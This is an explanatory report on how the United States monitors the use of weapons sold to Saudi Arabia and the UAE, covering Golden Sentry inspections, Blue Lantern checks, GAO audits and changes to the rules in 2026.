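# End-use monitoring and conditions on US weapons sold to Gulf states

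## How US weapons reach Gulf states and what the buyers promise

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are among the largest foreign buyers of American weapons. Like other buyers, they accept end-use terms, which require them to use the weapons only for agreed purposes, keep them secure, and get American consent before passing them to anyone else. Since Saudi Arabia and the UAE went to war in Yemen in 2015 with American military support, members of Congress and federal auditors have pressed for answers on whether anyone checks that Gulf governments keep these terms and whether breaches have consequences. The answers now also matter for AI chips, because the US government has begun to set similar conditions on the chips that American companies export to the same two countries.

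### Two routes of sale

A Gulf government can buy through the US government or straight from an American company.

A Foreign Military Sale is a deal between two governments. The Pentagon (the Defense Department, also called the Department of War since September 2025) buys the weapon from its maker or takes it from its own stocks, then transfers it to the buyer, often with training, spare parts and maintenance. The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2025) describes the steps. The buyer discusses its needs with American officials and sends a letter of request. An armed service or another part of the Pentagon works out the price and schedule and drafts the contract, called the Letter of Offer and Acceptance, while specialists decide whether the technology is safe to release to that buyer. The State Department approves or rejects the sale. If the sale is large enough,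 Congress gets advance notice, and the Pentagon withholds the letter until the review period ends. Once the buyer has signed and paid a deposit, the Pentagon can place orders. Manufacture, delivery and training follow, and that stage is normally the longest.

For some requests, the US embassy must also assess the buyer in writing before the buyer promises anything. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists the required contents in *Yemen* (2022), its audit of American military support to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The assessment must cover the buyer's human rights record, the potential for misuse of the weapons, and any training the buyer needs to lower the risk of accidentally harming civilians.

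In a direct commercial sale, the foreign government signs with the company. The US government is not a party to that agreement, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but the company still needs an export licence. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls grants or refuses it, according to the service's companion briefing, also called *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026). The type of sale matters for the life of the weapon. A government that wants to pass on something it bought commercially must apply to the same directorate through its embassy in Washington. The Pentagon team in the buyer's capital does not handle the request, according to the Pentagon's current manual, DSCA's *Chapter 8, End Use Monitoring (EUM)*. A Pentagon programme called Golden Sentry monitors government sales, and a State Department programme called Blue Lantern monitors commercial ones.

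### The three promises

Letters of Offer and Acceptance share standard terms. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which runs Foreign Military Sales for the Pentagon, publishes them as the *Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA) Standard Terms and Conditions*. Buyers' promises about the weapons' purpose, transfer and security are based on the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 and the Arms Export Control Act.

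Purpose comes from a list that Congress wrote into section 4 of the Arms Export Control Act, which is section 2754 of the U.S. Code's *Title 22*. The United States may sell weapons to friendly countries only for these uses:

- internal security;
- legitimate self-defence;
- preventing or hindering the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the means of delivering them;
- taking part in regional or collective arrangements consistent with the UN Charter, or in collective measures that the United Nations has requested to maintain or restore peace;
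- public works and other development projects by the armed forces of less developed countries.

The standard terms repeat the list and add any purpose the two governments named in a defence agreement. They also allow other uses if both governments agree in writing.

Section 4 leaves buyers a lot of room. It does not define legitimate self-defence or set rules on how a buyer may fight once it has a permitted reason. A government that bombs a neighbouring country on behalf of that country's recognised government can plausibly cite self-defence, a regional arrangement, or both. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have been in roughly that position in Yemen.

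Only one sentence in the standard terms mentions the laws of war. DSCA's *Revision of Section 2.2 of Letter of Offer and Acceptance Standard Terms* (2017) instructed the agency's contract writers to add it in March of that year, as the State Department had required. Letters issued in the first two years of the Yemen war did not include it. The sentence says that the purchaser "notes its obligations" under international humanitarian law and human rights law. In the next sentence the purchaser "agrees" to the permitted purposes, and the difference in verb looks deliberate. It is hard to see how a buyer could breach a promise merely to note something.

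Bombing a market or a school with no military role would be an obvious breach of purpose. Pentagon policy, as GAO describes it, is that officials should report any sign that a buyer is using American weapons against anything other than legitimate military targets. Confirmed breaches are much harder to find. The closest case in GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a later audit covering many countries, concerns an aircraft that a buyer was possibly using for unauthorised purposes. State Department officials decided that this was not a violation because the Letter of Offer and Acceptance had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use, and they told the embassy to get the requirements clarified.

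The promise on transfers is stricter. The buyer needs written US consent to give ownership or possession of a weapon to anyone other than its own officers, employees and agents, or those of the US government. Official texts call such a handover a third-party transfer; it is also known as a retransfer. An allied militia counts as a third party even if it fights on the buyer's side and the buyer pays it, unless its members are the buyer's officers, employees or agents. In one case described by GAO, a US embassy reported that a non-state actor was using US-supplied vehicles without authorisation, and the State Department ruled this a violation. GAO does not name the country.

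The buyer promises to give the weapon "substantially the same degree of security protection" that the United States would give it. This covers locks, fences and guards, and, for classified equipment, who may see it. GAO also describes a confirmed case in which the government of an unnamed country moved US-supplied fighter jets to bases the United States had not approved and flew them from there.

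The buyer also agrees to admit American inspectors on request, show them its inventory records, and let the United States verify reports of unauthorised use. The United States may cancel or suspend a sale in "unusual and compelling circumstances" when the national interest requires it, but only before delivery. Ownership normally passes to the buyer at the manufacturer's loading facility, and the standard terms contain no right to take a delivered weapon back. Both governments agree to settle disputes by talking to each other, so neither can go to an international tribunal. Any real penalty therefore has to come from American law and policy, mainly through a decision by the President or Congress to stop further sales.

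### Who approves, inspects and investigates

The State Department has the widest role. Its Bureau of Political-Military Affairs approves each Foreign Military Sale, and the bureau's Office of Regional Security and Arms Transfers decides on requests to retransfer weapons from government sales. That office also investigates suspected breaches and reports to Congress where the law requires it. The department therefore has to judge whether buyers are at fault while trying to keep good relations with them.

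DSCA administers the sales, runs Golden Sentry and keeps the central record of suspected violations. In 2022, GAO described the agency as reporting to the Pentagon's policy chief. In February 2026, the Pentagon moved it under the official in charge of acquisition. DSCA's announcement, *Department of War Finalizes Realignment of the Defense Security Cooperation Agency* (2026), lists the aims as efficiency, a stronger American industrial base and more burden-sharing with allies. It is not yet clear whether the move will change how closely anyone monitors buyers, but those aims have more to do with selling weapons than with checking on them.

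The security cooperation office, the Pentagon team posted in the buyer's country, is responsible for inspections (the current manual calls these teams Military Groups). In Saudi Arabia this is the US Military Training Mission, which had more than 140 advisers at the time of GAO's 2022 audit. Mission officials told GAO that the advisers mostly worked on preparing sales and coordinating with the Saudi defence ministry.

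This monitoring goes back to 1996, when Congress amended the Arms Export Control Act to require it. Congress set a modest standard, under which the programme must give "reasonable assurance" that buyers are complying, and only "to the extent practicable".

According to the Congressional Research Service, the executive branch must notify Congress 30 calendar days before issuing a Letter of Offer and Acceptance for major defence equipment worth $14 million or more, or for other defence articles and services worth $50 million or more. Smaller sales do not require this notice. During those 30 days, Congress can pass a joint resolution to block the sale, unless the President declares an emergency that requires the sale to go ahead.

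### How much the two countries bought

GAO's 2022 audit gives the best public count for the peak years of the Yemen war. Years here are US fiscal years, which start in October.

| | Saudi Arabia | UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Military Sales signed, 2015–2021 | 197 cases, $44.6 billion | 55 cases, $9.6 billion |
| Direct commercial sales licensed, 2015–2020 | $19 billion | $13 billion |
| All active Foreign Military Sales, including earlier contracts | $126.6 billion (January 2021) | $29.3 billion (June 2021) |

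The two countries paid with their own money, so Washington could not threaten to withdraw a subsidy. Individual government sales ran from $20,000 to $7.9 billion. Missiles made up 34 percent of the total value and equipment maintenance 14 percent. State Department officials pointed out to GAO that the missile figure includes air defence, which has little to do with the bombing of Yemen.

When GAO did its analysis, the Pentagon had collected about 32 percent of the value of the 2015–2021 contracts. DSCA told GAO that there is no typical collection rate, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much remained undelivered. Still, these sales take years to carry out, and until delivery the United States keeps its contractual right to suspend them.

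Commercial sales matter more for the UAE than for Saudi Arabia. Export licences for the UAE were worth more than government sales to it, even though the licence figures cover one year less. A licence only permits export, so actual shipments may have been smaller. But on these figures, more than half of what the UAE arranged to buy, by value, fell outside Golden Sentry.

The Pentagon also used a smaller channel, separate military-to-military agreements, to supply the two countries with at least $379 million in fuel, flight services and other logistical support from 2015 to 2021. This support, which included aerial refuelling, had no end-use monitoring requirement because the 1996 monitoring law does not apply to it.

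### The Yemen war and the Khashoggi killing

In March 2015 a coalition led by Saudi Arabia, with the UAE as the other main military power, began operations to restore Yemen's recognised government after the Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement backed by Iran, seized the capital, Sana'a. GAO cites a UN estimate that the coalition had carried out about 23,000 air strikes by August 2021, killing or injuring more than 18,000 civilians. In September 2018 the coalition admitted error in an attack that had killed more than 40 children. By 2021 almost 21 million people, two-thirds of Yemen's population, needed emergency aid. By then most of the other coalition members had reduced their role in the war, and the United States had paused some arms sales, partly because of civilian deaths.

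Jamal Khashoggi was a Saudi journalist who lived in the United States and criticised his government in columns for the *Washington Post*. On 2 October 2018 Saudi agents killed him inside the Saudi consulate in Istanbul, and US intelligence agencies later concluded that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had approved an operation to capture or kill him. The murder hardened opposition in Congress to further arms sales to Saudi Arabia, although the end-use terms do not cover such killings.

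A truce in Yemen held fairly well from 2022 until July 2026, when Saudi Arabia bombed Sana'a's international airport and the Houthis responded with missiles and drones. On 15 July, days after the airport strike, the State Department announced that it had approved a possible $1.96 billion arms sale to Saudi Arabia, according to DeCamp's *US Approves Nearly $2 Billion Arms Sale for Saudi Arabia* (2026), an article for the anti-war news site Antiwar.com. The package includes up to 20,000 kits that turn unguided rockets into precision weapons, and half of the guidance sections are for ground targets. DeCamp also relayed an *Axios* report that President Trump had approved the airport strike in a phone call with the crown prince. If that report is right, Trump had already agreed to the strike, even though his government would have to judge whether it was a permitted use of any American weapons.

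## How Golden Sentry inspections work

The legal basis for Golden Sentry is section 40A of the Arms Export Control Act, a monitoring requirement that Congress added in July 1996. The section leaves most practical decisions to the executive branch, including who inspects, how often, and what counts as an inspection.

### The standard in the law

Section 40A, printed in the U.S. Code as *End-use monitoring of defense articles and defense services*, requires the President to run a programme "designed to provide reasonable assurance", but only "to the extent practicable". The assurance must cover whether the buyer is keeping its three promises and whether the weapons are being used for the purposes for which the United States supplied them.

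That wording gives officials a lot of discretion. It requires a programme designed to give reasonable assurance, which is less than certainty, and a programme can meet that requirement even if it fails to give that assurance. Officials can plainly skip checks that would endanger inspectors because those aren't "practicable", and they could stretch the word to skip checks that cost too much or annoy an ally. Congress set no minimum number of inspections and no share of weapons that an American must see. As long as a programme exists and has a plausible plan, it would be hard to show that the executive branch had broken this part of the law.

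The next subsection is firmer and omits the words "to the extent practicable". Under it, the President "shall ensure" that the programme verifies the end use of weapons that contain sensitive technology, are particularly vulnerable to "diversion or other misuse", or could have significant consequences if diverted or misused. The programme must also prevent buyers from diverting the technology inside a weapon, for example by reverse engineering. On a plain reading, Congress wanted officials to check the most sensitive and dangerous weapons even when that was inconvenient.

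Congress also asked for a yearly report on the programme, including its costs and staff numbers. Under a 2002 amendment, the report must include the findings of monitoring, but only for small arms and light weapons. For jets, bombs and missiles, the President need only describe the "actions taken".

DSCA created Golden Sentry in response to section 40A. In December 2002, more than six years after the law passed, DSCA's memo *End Use Monitoring (EUM) Responsibilities in Support of the Department of Defense* (2002) divided the duties among Pentagon bodies and split the work into routine and enhanced monitoring. Its two objectives were to minimise security risks to the United States and its friends and to make sure that buyers complied with technology controls. The current manual's objective is almost the same. Golden Sentry has concentrated on protecting American technology since its early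 years, and GAO found in 2022 that the programme's activities were not designed to detect the use of weapons for unauthorised purposes.

How closely the Pentagon monitors a weapon generally depends on its type. According to DSCA's public summary, *Golden Sentry End-Use Monitoring Program*, the requirements apply equally to all buyers. A bomb sold to a government at war therefore normally gets the same monitoring as an identical bomb sold to a government at peace. However, officials can impose enhanced monitoring on a single sale of a weapon that would normally get the routine kind. DSCA's director can also change the monitoring level because of threats in the region or for "other compelling reasons".

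### Routine monitoring

Every weapon sold government to government gets routine monitoring unless DSCA has designated it for enhanced monitoring. DSCA tells security cooperation offices to look at American equipment whenever they visit a base for other work, and to gather information from embassy colleagues and other sources. The offices must make at least one observation every quarter and record it in a Pentagon database. Local embassy staff and American contractors may do this work under the supervision of a US official.

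GAO auditors saw this process when they visited foreign bases with local teams. On one visit, officials saw American-supplied helicopters undergoing maintenance. They then filled in a form that includes a question about whether they had reported a potential violation, and noted that they had found none. In another case, an official noticed vehicle markings that suggested the buyer had moved the vehicles to a unit the United States had not authorised. A trained observer on site can notice signs of a possible violation, but only if they are in view.

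The quarterly minimum does not rise with the size of the arsenal, so it is four observations a year for Saudi Arabia and for a country with a single American cargo plane. An active office may do far more. DSCA's list of equipment for routine checks includes aircraft and bombs, the main tools of an air war. But routine monitoring involves no full count and no check of serial numbers, so an office has no systematic way to notice that bombs are missing.

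DSCA asks for more attention to cluster munitions and white phosphorus, which carry extra restrictions on use. Offices should know what stocks a buyer has and how its forces are using them. The manual sets no separate inspection schedule for these weapons, so offices have to get this information mostly from observation and conversation.

### A hundred missiles under enhanced monitoring

Under enhanced monitoring, a US armed service certifies the buyer's storage site. The security cooperation office then checks every item by serial number, on arrival and every year afterwards, and inspects the site's security. The person in charge of these checks must be an American citizen employed by the US government.

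Suppose a Gulf air force buys 100 AMRAAMs, radar-guided missiles that fighter jets fire at other aircraft. The first safeguard is in the contract. Under DSCA's *Security Assistance Management Manual (SAMM), E-Change 166*, any Letter of Offer and Acceptance for AMRAAMs or their guidance sections had to include a special note on enhanced monitoring. Such notes set out how the buyer must guard and account for the weapons, though an inspector cannot yet know whether it will comply. The missiles also get their own line in the order, with a code that marks them for enhanced monitoring.

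Before delivery, security specialists from the armed service handling the sale visit the bunkers where the missiles will be stored and compare them with the Pentagon's standards in the DSCA manual for sensitive arms and explosives. If a site falls short, the buyer must correct the problem or provide an acceptable substitute, perhaps extra guards where an alarm is missing. No missile may go to an uncertified site, and the cost of certification is charged to the sale. The visit can show whether the building is fit to hold missiles, but not how carefully the buyer's troops will secure them after delivery.

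The armed service sends the serial numbers to DSCA before shipment, and DSCA enters them in the database. Within 90 days of delivery, someone from the security cooperation office must find each missile in the buyer's country and match its number to the list. This visit shows whether all 100 reached the buyer. If a missile were stolen on the way from the port, the inspector would discover the loss, though possibly three months later. If the buyer lent a missile to another force and got it back before the visit, the inspector would probably see nothing wrong.

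From then on, the office must see every missile in the country at least once a year, inspect the storage site, and go through the buyer's own inventory records. Imagine that at the second yearly count the inspector finds 92 missiles in the bunkers. The buyer explains that four are with a squadron deployed abroad, one is in the United States for repair, and pilots have fired three in training. The inspector handles each group differently:

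- The office records the four deployed missiles as unavailable and must inspect them within 90 days of their return. The regional US command can also ask the American team in the host country to count them there.
- The office confirms the repair with the American programme office or company that has the missile.
- For the three fired missiles there is nothing left to inspect, so the office depends on the buyer's report of the firing.

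The inspector has now seen 92 missiles, and American colleagues can vouch for one more. For now, the inspector has only the buyer's word on the other seven. In wartime, when a buyer fires many missiles and moves others between bases, more of them would be unverified, and Washington would learn less from the count. Even in peacetime, a perfect count would not show where each missile had been since the last visit, who had handled it, or what the fired ones had hit.

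Officials at one post told GAO that an inventory had revealed missing night-vision devices. When a missile disappears, the office must tell DSCA, the regional US command and the State Department immediately, then send DSCA a written account from the buyer within 30 days. If the inspector finds a lesser fault, such as a defective lock, the office asks the buyer to report within 60 days on what it is doing to fix the problem.

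If the buyer allows it, American officials attach security cables and labels to the missile containers. These seals save time from one count to the next and make tampering easier to spot.

 

An intact seal lets the inspector count a missile without opening its container. One official told GAO that he always checked the seals and, if one was broken, examined the missile for signs of tampering. A broken seal shows that somebody opened the container, which a maintenance crew may have had good reason to do. The inspector might find scratches or a missing guidance unit, but would probably find no sign that an engineer had measured or scanned the missile and put it back carefully.

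The last check comes when the missiles are too old to keep. The buyer needs the State Department's permission to dispose of them, and an American official must watch their destruction and file a certificate. This is the most conclusive check because the official knows those particular missiles no longer exist. For weapons under routine monitoring, the buyer's paperwork can be enough to confirm disposal.

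### Visits from Washington

DSCA also sends its own staff on compliance assessment visits. They examine both the security cooperation office and the buyer, and grade each on a four-step scale from "Outstanding" to "Unsatisfactory". The team checks whether the office did its inspections on time, kept accurate records and reported losses. It also checks whether the buyer stores the weapons securely, cooperates with inspectors and reports losses honestly. Team members go through files, visit storage sites and count a selection of weapons. The local office then has 90 days to report how it has corrected any faults.

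DSCA always gives notice of these visits. Under the timetable in its manual, it announces the year's visits at the start of the fiscal year. Ninety days before a visit, it tells the local office which weapons it wants to see, and it confirms the list a month later. The office, whose own work is under review, drafts the itinerary and may suggest dropping items from the list. At least 15 days before the visit, it must confirm with the buyer which weapons the team will see at each site and make sure that unit commanders have authorisation from their own headquarters.

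Two months' notice does little to undermine a count by serial number. A buyer that has sold a missile cannot produce another with the same number in that time, although it could recall one it had lent. Security lapses are easier to hide, because two months is enough time to repair a fence or train a guard. DSCA can also assess a country remotely, which is a less thorough check, according to its manual.

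By February 2025, DSCA's central record held 158 suspected incidents. GAO found that compliance visits had uncovered only four of them, including possible transfers to unauthorised maintenance facilities, while news reports and social media had revealed 12. These numbers are a poor measure of the visits' value, because the record is incomplete and the visits may also deter carelessness.

DSCA's director can order a focused verification check of particular weapons if there is an urgent concern, for example after an intelligence report. DSCA staff may do the check themselves, but under the current manual the security cooperation office in the country normally does it.

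### The criteria of May 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration changed how the Pentagon chooses weapons for enhanced monitoring. Executive Order 14383 of 6 February, published in the Federal Register as *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days to develop clear criteria with the State Department. The section containing this instruction, "Eliminating Inefficiencies in American Arms Transfers", also calls for a plan to reduce the "onerous" process for approving retransfers and sets up a group from the State, Defense and Commerce departments to coordinate end-use monitoring. The group's stated aims are to ensure compliance and reduce the risk of diversion.

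The administration presented the order mainly as a way to sell weapons faster. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Establishes the America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026) listed enhanced monitoring among the areas where departments should find efficiencies to cut delays and "cumbersome bureaucracy". The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, concluded in *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities* that the order's instructions on monitoring and retransfers mostly implied less regulation.

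DSCA issued the criteria on 13 May in a memo, *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026), which describes the changes as strengthening the programme. An armed service that wants enhanced monitoring for a weapon must now consider what would happen if the weapon or its secrets reached the wrong hands, using three criteria:

- **Critical programme information:** the United States could lose an important military or intelligence advantage.
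- **Embedded cryptography:** the loss could compromise the US military's secure communications.
- **Diversion threat:** someone could use the weapon for sabotage, insurrection or terrorism because it is easy to carry and hide, as a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile is.

A general, an admiral or a civilian of similar rank must sign the proposal to designate an item for enhanced monitoring, and both DSCA and the State Department's Bureau of Political-Military Affairs must approve it. Congress can also prompt a designation if enhanced monitoring would settle members' concerns about a proposed sale, which could matter for contested sales to the Gulf.

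There are reasons to believe DSCA. Written criteria make it harder for a service to overlook a sensitive weapon, and a service needs an equally senior signature to propose moving a weapon back to routine monitoring. The inspections have not become weaker either. DSCA's earlier chart, *Standard Process Flow of Defense Articles Designation for Enhanced End Use Monitoring*, included the contract note, the certification of storage before delivery and the register of serial numbers, and all three remain.

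However, the criteria are narrower than section 40A, in which Congress called for verification of weapons whose diversion "or other misuse" could have significant consequences. All three of DSCA's criteria concern the buyer losing control of weapons or secrets, and none covers harm the buyer itself might do. An ordinary unguided bomb has no cryptography, contains few secrets and is too large for a person to conceal, so it would be unlikely to meet any of the criteria even if it could kill many civilians. The earlier test was probably no broader on this point, since DSCA's 2023 chart began with the armed services' own requirements for transport, physical security and accountability.

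The procedure also makes it easier to take weapons off the list than to add them. Each service must review every year whether weapons under enhanced monitoring still need it, but DSCA requires no similar review of weapons under routine monitoring. The State Department must approve an addition, while the chart for removals lists only Pentagon offices. A removal can also apply to weapons already sold, because DSCA then tells the services how to remove the enhanced-monitoring terms from existing contracts. If DSCA moved AMRAAMs to routine monitoring, the yearly count of the 100 missiles in the example would end.

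The recurring review and the removal procedure both predate the May 2026 memo. DSCA's *Update to Chapter 8 Enhanced End Use Monitoring Designation Process Flow* (2023) introduced them after recommendations from the Pentagon's inspector general. Both are sensible, because inspectors' time is limited and a technology that was secret 20 years ago may now be common. But an order to eliminate inefficiencies gives the services a new reason to use the removal procedure. The memo looks more likely to narrow enhanced monitoring than to extend it, though inspections of the weapons that stay on the list should be as strict as before.

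Outsiders cannot easily test that prediction because the list of covered weapons is not public. In April 2025 DSCA moved it to a website that requires a Pentagon identity card, according to *Establishment of the Common Access Card-Enabled SAMM Site* (2025). The memo names the contract notes that moved at the same time, including those for AMRAAMs, Javelin anti-tank missiles, Tomahawk cruise missiles, shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, night-vision devices and certain drones. These notes indicate roughly what the list covered then, but not what DSCA has removed since.

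### Where inspectors cannot go

All of these checks depend on reaching the weapons. For its 2025 audit, GAO interviewed officials from ten security cooperation offices. Several said they had been unable to travel to sites holding weapons under enhanced monitoring, either because of dangers such as active conflict or because the buyer restricted access. The buyers' restrictions are more worrying, since buyers promise in their contracts to admit American inspectors.

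*Conducting End Use Monitoring in a Hostile Environment* (DSCA, 2022), a memo issued on 21 December 2022, allowed buyers to count their own weapons where American officials could not go. DSCA explained that the existing rules were designed for peacetime and that site visits in a combat zone could get officials killed. Buyers could instead submit inventories, barcode scans, reports of losses and firings, or receipts signed by the units holding the weapons. The American office would then record each weapon still in the buyer's possession as "Observed by Partner Nation".

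Under the memo's conditions, a general or equivalent at the regional US command had to endorse a description of the danger and the areas affected, and the buyer had to sign a plan for how it would count the weapons. If possible, American officials were to count all the weapons before they entered the danger zone.

DSCA has since tightened these rules. Its current manual requires the count before shipment, and only the agency's director can declare a hostile environment in which buyers may report on themselves. An ambassador or military commander can still declare an area too dangerous for staff, but that does not change the inspection rules. With DSCA's permission, the local office marks the weapons there as unavailable for security reasons.

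Self-reporting works best with a buyer that wants to keep track of its weapons. Such a buyer may find and admit losses that Americans would not have noticed. GAO counted 15 incidents in DSCA's record that buyers had reported themselves, and officials told GAO that some governments were more willing or able to do this than others. A buyer that has secretly passed weapons to a militia would have to report evidence against itself, and a barcode scan does not prove that the weapon was present. If Houthi attacks like those of July 2026 made Saudi bases too dangerous for inspectors, DSCA could decide to rely on the buyer's own reports and scans.

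The December 2022 memo also changed the instructions for reporting misuse. Until then, DSCA had told its offices that it was "particularly important" to report any sign of American weapons "being used against anything other than a legitimate military target". The new text drops those words and keeps a general duty to report use "for unauthorized purposes". The memo gives no reason. An American officer in Riyadh who hears that a Saudi jet has bombed a market must still report a suspected breach, but now has to work out whether the bombing fell outside the broad purposes that Congress allows.

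## Checks on commercial sales and the 2011 audit of six Gulf states

When a Gulf government buys weapons from an American company, Golden Sentry's yearly counts and storage inspections do not apply. The State Department monitors these sales through Blue Lantern, which has no list of weapons that officials must always check. Staff in Washington pick out licences that look risky and ask the embassy in the buyer's country to make enquiries. They do not request enquiries for the great majority of licences.

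### How a Blue Lantern check works

Congress laid the ground for this approach in 1988, when it required standards for identifying high-risk commercial exports. According to GAO's *Persian Gulf* (2011), an audit of monitoring in six Gulf states, the State Department looks for warning signs in three places:

- the parties, such as an unfamiliar buyer or one with a bad record;
- the goods, if they are especially sensitive, such as drones or night vision devices;
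- the shipment, such as a route through several countries or a vague delivery date.

The department also compares names on applications with a watch list of about 295,000 entities, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, which summarises the programme's annual reports. Staff reviewed 173,514 possible matches in fiscal year 2025 and started just over 390 checks, so a possible match rarely leads to a check.

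Before granting a licence, officials can check that the buyer exists, ordered the goods, can store them securely and understands the American rules. They can also check between licensing and shipment if new information turns up. After shipment, they can ask whether the goods reached the party named on the licence, how that party is using them, and whether anyone not named on the licence took part in the deal. A check before licensing gives the department more power because it can still refuse the licence. Once the weapons are abroad, a bad result mostly affects the buyer's next application.

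The State Department sends its questions to the embassy by cable. Embassy staff may telephone, write or visit, and the ambassador can ask the security cooperation office to help, according to a textbook from the Pentagon's training university, DSCU. When GAO examined the programme, neither the law nor department policy required anyone to visit the buyer. The embassy reports back, and officials in Washington close the case as favourable or unfavourable.

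A case is likely to end as unfavourable if officials cannot confirm that the deal is legitimate, if a party seems untrustworthy, or if they find other troubling discrepancies. That is a lower bar than proof of wrongdoing. In fiscal year 2025 the department closed more than 350 cases and judged 27 percent of them unfavourable, or roughly 95. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg list the leading causes:

- a refusal to cooperate (55 cases);
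- damaging information or an unreliable foreign party (29);
- no confirmation of the order or of receipt (20);
- no confirmation that the foreign party existed (9);
- a lack of secure storage (5).

These add up to more than 95, so some cases must have had several causes.

After an unfavourable result, the department can deny the application or return it without action, remove a party from a licence, or refer the case to its compliance office. It can also add the party to the watch list, which makes a check on that party's later applications more likely.

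### The share of licences checked

The best figures for the Gulf date from fiscal years 2005 to 2010. According to GAO, the State Department approved 11,754 licences for exports to the six states in that period, and embassies there completed 169 checks, only 95 of them after shipment. All checks equalled 1.4 percent of the number of licences, and post-shipment checks equalled 0.8 percent. The checks and licences do not match exactly, because some checks concerned licences from earlier years and some licences never led to a delivery.

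Embassy staff made 87 of the checks in the UAE and 42 in Saudi Arabia. Members of Congress had worried about illicit shipments to Iran through the UAE, which may explain the difference.

A current percentage is harder to calculate because the State Department's country tables, *Direct Commercial Sales Authorizations to Foreign Countries and International Organizations for Fiscal Year 2024* (2026), give quantities and dollar values but not the number of licences. The authorised values also don't indicate how much equipment buyers received that year. For Bahrain, the tables show $151.6 million authorised and less than $200,000 shipped.

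Five percent of the checks that the department started in fiscal year 2025, or about 20, were in the Middle East and North Africa. If the six Gulf states still receive about 1,960 licences a year, their average from 2005 to 2010, then 20 checks would cover roughly 1 percent of those licences. The true share is probably lower, since some of the checks must have been in other countries in the region.

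Checks in the Gulf have almost certainly become rarer. The six states averaged 28 completed checks a year in the earlier period, more than the department started across the whole region in 2025. Meanwhile, the value of commercial sales authorised worldwide rose nearly 13 percent to $226.8 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. International Defense Sales Rose 4 Percent In Fiscal 2025*.

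Officials judged 33 percent of closed cases in the region unfavourable in 2025, down from 55.3 percent in 2024, when the worldwide figure was 36 percent, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The region has so few cases, however, that a handful of results can change its rate substantially. Staff also choose cases because they look suspicious, so neither regional rate can be generalised to all Gulf buyers.

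### What GAO examined in 2011

GAO carried out its audit of Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE between October 2010 and November 2011, at the request of three members of the House of Representatives. Its auditors analysed inventory data and export licences, interviewed the American officials responsible for monitoring in each country, and watched inspections in Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

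The auditors selected 34 Blue Lantern cases, 25 at random and nine because they were high priority or involved night vision devices. In 11 of them, officials in Washington had never asked an embassy to do anything. After setting aside checks before licensing and checks on brokers, the auditors had 13 checks on equipment after shipment, five of which they had picked deliberately. This sample was large enough to reveal weaknesses but too small to calculate how common they were.

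The audit is also 15 years old. It predates the Yemen war, and both departments have since revised their procedures, so it cannot show how well officials monitor Gulf buyers today. GAO's 2025 audit covers weapons that the US government provided, not commercial sales. The 2011 audit is still useful for understanding how Blue Lantern was designed, especially officials' discretion to close a case without visiting the buyer. The State Department defended that discretion at the time and had kept it when GAO last reported on the matter in 2016.

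### Missing records in Golden Sentry

In August 2011 the Pentagon's database listed 14,367 items in the Gulf that had come under enhanced monitoring. Buyers had disposed of or fired in training 946 of these and had lost another 63 (50 night vision devices and 13 anti-tank missiles). American officials had seen 81 percent of the remaining 13,358. Most of those they had not seen were night vision devices in Saudi Arabia that were deployed or otherwise unavailable. The database could not show whether officials had carried out earlier counts on time.

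Officials kept few records of storage checks. Buyers of AMRAAM missiles had to secure storage sites with fences, lighting, locks, alarms and surveillance. The Pentagon had written checklists for inspecting these sites, but five of the six officials responsible for monitoring in the Gulf told GAO they used them only as a loose guide, and most did not fill them in or keep them. The sixth official, in Qatar, had nothing to inspect with a checklist. Only one of the six kept records of routine monitoring.

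The inspectors may have checked every lock, but without records nobody could confirm it afterwards. The Pentagon replied that GAO had overstated the flaws and that every office had followed existing policy. This was a fair defence of the inspectors, but it did little to justify a policy that did not formally require them to record their checks. In April 2012 the Pentagon began to require completed checklists and a record of routine monitoring at least once a quarter, according to GAO's follow-up.

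### Blue Lantern cases closed without a visit

American officials visited the buyer in only three of the 13 Blue Lantern cases, and Pentagon staff made one of those visits. In most of the other ten, the embassy asked the host government whether the goods had arrived. Embassy staff visited private middlemen in five of the ten.

One case concerned night vision devices for the UAE armed forces. In a cable, the State Department had explicitly asked the embassy to visit, verify the serial numbers, and confirm that the devices were secure and used only for the licensed purpose. Fourteen months later, the UAE armed forces faxed the embassy to confirm delivery but did not mention use. The department told GAO that it had not requested a visit, although GAO had the cable, and that written assurances were enough from a government with a good record.

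Delays also undermined other checks. US officials waited three years to ask about night vision devices shipped to Qatar, and by then the commercial buyer had moved and the embassy could not account for them. In Saudi Arabia, GAO auditors accompanied an embassy official who tried to count 766 devices, but Saudi authorities told him that units across the country already had them. Two months later, the embassy still had no written confirmation of where 128 of them were. The State Department said it had waited for the final shipment so that one check could cover everything. That was reasonable, but it did not explain why officials then waited another 18 months.

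The department also closed two cases as favourable before the buyer had the goods. In the UAE, a middleman was still holding a thermal camera meant for the armed forces. In Oman, the buyer was waiting for more than 100 firearms that US customs officers had seized. The department replied that it had confirmed both deals were genuine and that closing such cases early was standard practice.

Unknown trading companies deserve more scrutiny than national armies, but armies also lose equipment. Kuwait, for example, had lost 115 night vision devices that it bought from the US government. A buyer's letter is also weak evidence that the buyer is keeping its promises.

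### Night vision devices by two routes

Night vision devices were the only technology that the Gulf states had bought by both routes and that the Pentagon counted by serial number. They let troops find and hit opponents in the dark. Terrorist groups want them, and the portable kind is easy to carry off. Both departments required buyers to store the devices securely and keep inventories. The table, based on GAO's findings on portable devices, shows how American officials' checks on these requirements differed before October 2011.

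| | Bought from the US government | Bought from a company |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers | Recorded in a Pentagon database | Not collected systematically; the State Department could ask the exporter |
| Check on delivery | Required for every device | Depended on whether staff selected the licence |
| Later counts | Required every year for the newest type; half of the older type each year | None from 2005 to 2010 |
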